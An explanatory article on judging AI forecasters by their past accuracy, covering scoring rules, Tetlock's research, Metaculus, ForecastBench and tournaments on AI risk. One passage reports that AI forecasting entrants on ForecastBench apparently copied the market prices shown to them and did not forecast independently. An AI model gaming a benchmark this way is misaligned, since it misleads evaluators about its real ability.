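# Weighting AI Forecasters and Experts by Their Forecasting Track Records

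## Why past accuracy is used to decide whom to believe about AI

Weighting AI forecasters by their track records means giving more influence to those whose earlier predictions were more accurate when forming a view about the future of artificial intelligence. An AI forecaster here is a person or group that makes forecasts about AI, such as a laboratory researcher, a philosopher or a team of hobbyists, not an AI system that produces forecasts. A track record is the set of a forecaster's past predictions whose outcomes are now known. The practice comes largely from the psychology of political forecasting, and above all from work that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began in the 1980s.

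People need some rule for deciding whom to believe because those who have thought about AI for years assign very different probabilities to it causing a catastrophe, and discussion does not reliably bring them together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, explained their probabilities for various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Both groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. A newcomer who reads the same arguments is worse placed than the participants were, and still has to settle on a probability, or at least a rough sense of how worried to be.

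### Deference and its grounds

Most people in that position defer. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view instead of one's own independent view, or instead of taking the time to form one. It distinguishes deferring to authority, as when an employee follows an instruction she thinks is mistaken, from epistemic deferring, where one person gives weight to another's view because the other is better placed to know. Only epistemic deferring is relevant here. The argument for it is that on most questions we can identify someone who, given the facts we have, would judge better than we would, so if we want accuracy above all and will do the work of finding that person, we should go with their judgement. People can also defer partially. In Cotton-Barratt's example, someone is choosing between two jobs, and their friends all prefer the job they are leaning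 against. The friends' opinion might tip a close call without overturning a clear preference.

Deferring to someone can go wrong if you pick the wrong person. Cotton-Barratt also describes a less obvious problem, which arises in communities where many people defer to one another without saying so. If ten people all put the risk at 20%, they may each have judged it independently, or nine may have copied the tenth.

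Knowledge of the subject is the usual basis for choosing whom to believe, and the easiest to check, since it shows on a CV. People choose doctors and lawyers this way. But a person can know a great deal about how AI systems work without ever having had feedback on forecasts of how those systems will affect the world. Quality of argument would be a better basis if newcomers could judge it, but they lack that ability. Past accuracy is much easier for them to use because they don't need to understand the subject. They only need someone to have made predictions clear enough to check, and someone to have checked them. In 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record in questioning how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk.

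### Scoring a forecast

A prediction that something "might happen" cannot be checked, so research on accuracy uses numerical probabilities and resolved questions (those whose answers have been settled by criteria fixed in advance). The standard measure is the Brier score, which was first used for weather forecasts. The score for each question is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster's score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

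Suppose one forecaster gives an event 90% and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. The bold forecaster gains a little by being right and loses a lot by being wrong, and this has a useful consequence. If events of this kind in fact happen nine times in ten, the 90% forecaster will average 0.09 and the 60% forecaster 0.18. If they happen six times in ten, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. (Some researchers double the score, so that it runs from 0 to 2 and a permanent 50% earns 0.5, which can mislead anyone comparing figures across papers.)

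Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a person who gives every event the base rate, the frequency with which such events generally occur, can be well calibrated and have no skill at telling which ones will happen. The Brier score rewards both calibration and this skill.

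### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost twenty years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that it collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. These included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that the experts usually rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, retaining or strengthening its position at the next election.

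Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to outdo experts from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that in political and economic forecasting, knowing more than about what an attentive newspaper reader knows helps disconcertingly little, even for people with doctorates, professorships or Nobel Prizes.

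Tetlock has since objected that the study did not show experts to be no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, though many readers drew that conclusion. The average hid a difference between two groups of experts. Those who applied one big idea everywhere and spoke with great confidence, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than chance. The "foxes", who drew on many sources and hedged more, beat chance and sometimes beat the simple rules. Qualifications did not separate the two groups. Fame was, if anything, a bad sign, since *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists a correlation of 0.33 in Tetlock's data between how much in demand experts were and how overconfident they were. The experts were anonymous and had no contest to win, so the study measured their ordinary performance and perhaps not their best.

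### The Good Judgment Project and the persistence of skill

Forecasters' past scores may identify the accurate ones even if credentials do not. The evidence comes mainly from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions the agency chose, on subjects from the price of crude oil to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning programme, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of a season, the project ranked its forecasters by accuracy and put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams.

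The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other programmes by 40%, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also reports a margin of 25 to 30% over a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* includes a correction attributing such margins to the project's best aggregation method, though people often quote them as the superforecasters' own. The method also made the combined forecasts more extreme, which helped a good deal, and training and teamwork contributed as well. Individual superforecasters still did almost as well as the method.

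For deciding whom to believe, the size of the margin matters less than whether the same people stayed accurate. If high scores were luck, this year's best forecasters would be average next year. The table gives correlations, measured in several ways, between forecasters' accuracy on one set of questions and their accuracy on another. A correlation of 0 would mean that the earlier record is no help in predicting later accuracy, and 1 would mean that it predicts later accuracy exactly. The last two rows come from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which analysed a follow-up tournament called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

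| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, one year to the next | 0.65 | AI Impacts |
| Same project, leaderboard ranks in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Same project, two random halves of the questions | 0.75 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Same project, earnings ranks in its prediction markets | 0.25 and 0.18 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
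| Follow-up tournament, volunteers, earlier and later questions | 0.36 to 0.40 | Himmelstein and colleagues |
| Follow-up tournament, paid participants, earlier and later questions | 0.54 to 0.60 | Himmelstein and colleagues |

All of these correlations are well above zero, and the advice to trust past accuracy rests on this, but they are also some way below 1. At 0.65, a forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average this year should be about 0.65 of a standard deviation better next year; at 0.4, she should keep less than half of her lead. The figures within a single project probably differ because of which forecasters the researchers counted and whether they compared scores or ranks, so I would not rely on the top figure alone.

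Superforecasters stayed accurate more consistently than such numbers suggest. Roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, and Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that, as a group, they did not show the expected regression toward the average for two years in a row. But they had also been given a flattering title and excellent teammates, and Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Their continued accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a track record alone predicts later performance.

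Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than the alternatives do. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected, scores on political knowledge tests correlated with accuracy at about 0.1 to 0.2. A researcher's h-index, a measure of how much other scholars cite them, correlated with it at 0 to 0.15.

### Other subjects and longer horizons

Almost all of this evidence concerns geopolitics and the near future. Questions in the IARPA tournament generally concerned events between a month and a year away. Questions in the follow-up tournament stayed open for an average of 68 days in one season and 87 in the other. The organisers of the original tournament also tried to pick questions on which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. These questions are very different from the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of the century.

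There is little evidence on longer horizons, partly because old long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that many were too imprecise to judge, and that others depend on information that is no longer available or reliable. Tetlock wrote in his 2015 book *Superforecasting* that expert accuracy in his first study had declined toward chance by five years out, and that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

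His later work softens this a little. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to a side exercise of the first study, in which 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change. By 2022 the outcomes were known. On nuclear weapons, people who had worked professionally on the subject averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the equivalent scores were 0.097 and 0.092, which is no real difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts reached further ahead. A further analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the nuclear specialists a discrimination score of 0.97 at 25 years and the generalists 0.89. This score is the chance that a forecaster gave a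 higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

These impressive scores should be discounted because few countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a person who answered "0%" to every nuclear question would have scored about 0.08. Across both topics, participants answered "0%" 65% of the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, that the exercise was rushed, and that ranking Pakistan above Iceland as a nuclear risk took no great skill.

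The study is also limited as evidence about track records because it compared specialists with generalists. It did not check whether the people with the best short-range records also did best at 25 years. It does show that some things can be foreseen 25 years ahead and that knowing the subject can help; the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons even grew as the forecasts extended further ahead. This favours domain experts, who are chosen for their professional knowledge and not for their accuracy.

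### What the advice needs

An AI forecaster's past accuracy is a good reason to believe what they say about the long run only if two things are true. The first is that the record is long enough to show skill. If each event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% is better than one who always says 80%. But the better forecaster will still be behind about a quarter of the time after ten independent events, and about a tenth of the time after forty. Himmelstein and colleagues found something similar with real people. Before about 20 questions had resolved, tests of intelligence and thinking style were useful guides to later accuracy. After that, past performance was the better guide. But until about 40 questions had resolved, the most informative part of past performance was how many forecasts a person had made. Only afterwards was it how accurate they had been.

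The other is that the skill carries over from the questions in the record to the question at hand. Within politics, it partly does. In Tetlock's first study, calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it, and calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on longer-term ones, though "longer" mostly meant a few years. A forecast about advanced AI involves both a different subject and a longer horizon. Superforecasters' results on the AI questions that have resolved test whether the skill carries over to the new subject. The tournaments provide no correlation between short-term accuracy and accuracy over several decades, and they can't provide one before the 2030s even for the people who first entered in 2011.

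## Scoring a forecaster and turning the score into a weight

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster. Someone who gives every event the right probability *p* averages a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and about 0.05 for events with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster who answers easy questions can therefore score better than an excellent one who answers hard ones. This problem is common in forecasting about AI, where one person may have a record only on chip exports and another only on benchmark scores.

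### Comparing forecasts on the same question

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people publish probabilities, deals with this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. It starts from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, the log score rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, and the Brier score hardly separates a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%.

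Metaculus turns the log score into two others. For a yes/no question they are:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2

Peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *pᵢ*)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the *pᵢ* are the probabilities everyone else gave to it. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and the event happens. Her Baseline score is +68 (it would have been −132 if the event had not happened). If two other people said 60% and 50%, her Peer score is +38. If both had also said 80%, her Baseline score would still be +68, but her Peer score would be 0 because all three forecasts were equally good.

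Peer scores depend on who else is forecasting, so an average score among professionals may reflect more skill than a high score among beginners. Forecasters can also earn high Peer scores by copying. Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median of all forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, averages a Peer score of 14.8. Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Anyone who copied it would build an excellent record while adding no information, so Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

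### How Metaculus has done on AI

In May 2023 Metaculus analysed all its resolved AI questions, on subjects from hardware and funding to legislation and export bans. The 64 binary (yes/no) questions received 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the 88 continuous questions, whose answers are numbers or dates, received 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. On a continuous question, the forecaster assigns probabilities across a range of values. The scoring rule treats this as a series of yes/no forecasts, such as whether the value will be below 10 or below 11, and averages their Brier scores.

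The analysis compared the Community Prediction with the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with better records and then "extremised" the result by pushing probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | 64 binary questions | 88 continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction (plain median) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (weighted and extremised) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
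| Forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.25 | 0.172 |

This is mixed evidence on whether weighting by track record works on AI questions. The weighted forecast did better on binary questions and worse, by a smaller margin, on continuous ones. Neither result isolates the effect of the weighting, because extremising could explain both. Extremising had helped in the Good Judgment Project, but Metaculus staff explained in the discussion of the analysis that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst continuous questions, so extremising made those forecasts worse.

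Metaculus was also responding to a critic who had called its forecasts on binary AI questions "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller sample. Metaculus replied that the full set scored 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. It added that even perfect forecasters score poorly on hard questions. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

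The simulation shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but that doesn't demonstrate skill. Always answering 50% is also a very easy baseline to beat. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve "No", and if the AI questions did too, answering 30% to every one would have scored 0.21. On that assumption, the plain median was barely better than this base-rate forecast, while the weighted forecast, at 0.182, still beat it.

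In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so the errors roughly cancelled when all the questions were pooled. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead.

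The Metaculus Prediction averaged a log score of 0.701 on these questions (higher is better, and log scores on continuous questions can be positive). Forecasts on a smaller set from late 2019 and early 2020, which Metaculus gave to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 resolved continuous questions. Because the two groups answered different questions, the averages don't show whether the second group scored higher because its forecasters were better.

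The forecasts behind these results came due before, or not long after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A crowd that has watched AI since then may have corrected its errors or made new ones. The comparisons Metaculus published in 2026 include AI as one of seventeen categories but give no separate score for it, so they show only how accurate the site's best forecasters are in general.

### From a score to a weight

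The simplest way to use a record is a weighted average of probabilities. If Ana says 40% and Tom says 10%, and Ana's weight is *w*, the combined forecast is 40*w* + 10(1 − *w*) per cent. The difficulty is choosing *w*, and some algebra helps. Let *A* and *T* be Ana's and Tom's true long-run Brier scores, and let *M* be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The Brier score of the combined forecast is then exactly

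*wA* + (1 − *w*)*T* − *w*(1 − *w*)*M*

The last term is the benefit of averaging, and it grows as the two disagree more. The best weight for Ana is ½ + (*T* − *A*)/(2*M*), up to a maximum of 1. If her score is better by 0.03 and their forecasts typically differ by 25 percentage points, *M* is 0.0625 and her weight should be 0.74. Tom still gets about a quarter of the weight, even though he is known to be worse, because some of his errors offset hers.

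In practice, we can observe only the gap in the two forecasters' records, and much of that gap may be luck. Suppose the difference between their Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√*n*. After 20 questions it is 0.045, which is larger than the true gap of 0.03. The true gap equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, only at about 180 questions. Even then, the observed gap has only an even chance of clearing the threshold. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 350 questions.

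When the record is short, it is sensible to move the weights closer to equality. If true differences between forecasters like these average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03, the best estimate of the true gap is the observed gap multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 44), where 44 is 0.2² divided by 0.03². The table assumes that Ana's observed lead is 0.03 at every record length.

| Resolved questions | Share of the observed gap to believe | Ana's weight | Combined forecast |
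|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 20 | 31% | 0.57 | 27% |
| 180 | 80% | 0.69 | 31% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.74 | 32% |

All these numbers are assumptions, and if forecasters differed more in skill, it would be reasonable to trust a record sooner. If anything, the numbers overstate how much to trust a record on AI questions, because those questions are often not independent. One unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once, and someone who happened to be optimistic that year will appear to have been right a dozen times. To limit this, Metaculus gives less weight to closely related questions in its tournaments.

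Metaculus also roughly applies the pull towards equality in its tournament rankings. It ranks entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, not the average, so skipping a question counts the same as an average performance on it. In spring 2026, one entrant had an average good enough for the top five but had answered only 51 of 297 questions, and finished 41st.

Those tournaments, called FutureEval, provide a better test of selection by track record than the 2023 analysis did. Metaculus ranks the entrants, which are AI systems it calls bots, on one set of questions and then compares teams of them with ten professional forecasters on a separate set. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so 0 is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports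 that a team of the ten best-ranked bots scored −0.26 that summer, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. So dropping entrants with poor records helped a great deal, but relying on the one with the best record was worse than averaging several good ones.

The spring ranking was based on 198 questions, about as many as the example above requires. The entrants also varied widely, from elaborate research systems to simple programs running older models. Selection would help less among a handful of serious AI researchers, because their skill may differ much less and none of them has 198 resolved forecasts.

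### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can build long records quickly because they can answer hundreds of questions in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, sets 500 questions per round. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts up to 3,076 resolved questions per AI system from prediction markets and forecasting sites alone. The 39 superforecasters on the same leaderboard forecast once, in July 2024, and 57 of their questions from such sources have resolved.

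Early in 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

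The newest AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, treats the problem as more serious. The company objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise. It also suspects entrants of copying the market price, because ForecastBench shows it to them and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

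Dominus's analysis supports part of that suspicion. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. When ForecastBench withheld the price from its own basic models, they did barely better than always saying 50%. A high score on these questions therefore largely reflects the market's accuracy, and no comparably informative price exists for what AI will do by 2100.

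Metaculus avoids the main difficulties because its professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, the professionals can confer, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals have won every season so far. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer it was −0.26, though individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

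An AI system leads on ForecastBench's market questions, while humans lead on Metaculus. Neither lead is big enough to rule out luck. Metaculus has the fairer design but used only 99 shared questions in the spring, so a real difference of a few points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

The Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions a season, is even noisier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again partway through the summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. He works with a company that builds one of those systems.

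If the rough parity between AI and human forecasters on general questions extended to questions about AI, it would be very useful for deciding whom to believe about AI, since anyone can consult an AI system for a few dollars. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, doubts that it does. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. AI has since solved one. A single such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since one in twenty events that good forecasters put at 5% should happen, and people remember the misses. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, though some experts Alexander consulted do not think there is a problem.

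The long records do not resolve this, because they consist mostly of questions about other subjects that close within months. They also come partly from systems that no longer exist, since builders can replace the underlying model mid-season. Alexander ran into this problem when he asked two AI systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause his movement supports, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

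## What resolved questions about AI show, and how few there are

The most direct test of whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts debated threats to humanity and hardly changed each other's minds. They also answered shorter-run questions so that researchers could later compare their accuracy with their long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some were about AI, and the rest were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

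Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

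Although the two groups tied overall, superforecasters underestimated progress in AI by more than experts did, and experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI was the field where it happened. If so, the experts' better results on AI are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

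### Four surprises with one cause

The AI results that stand out are three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome, and the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
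| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the product of the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion about which group to trust on AI progress would then end up more than 98% confident in the experts.

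But the four outcomes were not independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so a participant who underestimated that in 2022 was wrong about all four for the same reason. If the outcomes always occurred together, the last three would add nothing to the first, and the evidence would be a single ratio between 2 and 4. Our undecided reader would then be 67% to 80% confident in the experts. The right figure is probably a little higher, because the outcomes don't always occur together. For example, a model can do well on multiple-choice exams without being able to write an Olympiad proof.

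This is only an illustration, because it treats each group's figure as one person's forecast when participants within each group disagreed a good deal. The experts were also wrong, but less so than the superforecasters. They gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

Giving more weight to the tournament's most accurate participants would leave its estimate of AI risk roughly where it was. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the groups were furthest apart on AI. But the most accurate individuals did not lean clearly towards either group's view. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close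 to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament's null result makes a strong link between forecasting skill and views on risk unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest one, because luck accounts for much of anyone's score on 38 questions. If half the variation in scores were luck and the true correlation were 0.2, the expected correlation in the data would be about 0.14. With 169 participants, its standard error would be about 0.08, so the study would miss the link about half the time. It would almost certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.5.

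A survey entirely about AI had a similar result. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of the year's developments from 421 people. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

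| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
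| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters mostly predicted benchmark results well but were worse at predicting effects on the wider world. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected them by then, but the difference was not significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. One may think that a model with excellent scores is close to replacing researchers, while the other thinks that the hardest parts of the job never appear in a benchmark. More forecasting questions about benchmarks would not settle that disagreement. The survey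 also provides little evidence about people who are relaxed about AI, because three-quarters of participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

Individual rankings from the survey deserve even less weight, since they rest on about ten resolved questions. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. In January 2026 she forecast the length of the software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By early March that forecast already looked clearly too conservative, she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Neither the third place nor the one miss is enough to judge how good a forecaster she is.

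### The thin-record objection

The main objection to weighting AI forecasters by track record is that there is too little record to use. Tetlock himself described the difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which calls existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

The shortage of resolved questions is worst for individual forecasters. Under the assumptions used earlier, it takes about 180 independent questions to tell apart two forecasters whose accuracy differs moderately, and the tournament has resolved 38 on all subjects. Metaculus had scored 152 AI questions by 2023, but its users made only about five forecasts each on the yes/no questions.

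Shared causes reduce these numbers further. If a forecaster's errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 38 questions are worth between four and five independent ones, and 180 are worth only slightly more, because the total can't exceed five at that correlation.

The questions that resolve are also unrepresentative. Organisers prefer quantities that someone publishes on a known date, so they ask more about benchmarks and company revenues than about whether AI systems will pursue goals that nobody gave them. Even questions that seem resolvable can turn out not to be. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so AI Digest could not resolve its question about it. When no fact will settle a question, organisers sometimes rely on a vote. Forecasting Research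 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) was criticised for presenting a forecast of one such vote as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had forecast what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description, and the institute corrected its wording.

The tournament's next set of questions does not resolve until 2030, and some run to 2050, but people are choosing careers and policies now. Waiting does not help with questions about extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. The institute has tried scoring participants on how well they predict one another's answers, which can be done immediately. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. But this method rewards knowing what other people think, and a whole field of forecasters can be wrong together, as both groups' surprise at AI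 progress shows.

### More questions each year

Supporters of track records can reply that the shortage of resolved questions is temporary. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe.

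The early results show more underestimation. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That looks like a five-year error, though a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems and the model solved five.

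In a second case, from spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, again measured by how long it takes a human expert. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

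The same survey shows how quickly a group's record can go out of date. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By May 2026 they had raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts had, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. A reader who gave superforecasters less weight because their 2022 forecasts of AI progress were too slow would be discounting views that many of them no longer hold.

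The two groups are now close on some measures of harm as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Part of the gap in the earlier tournament may have come from recruitment. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

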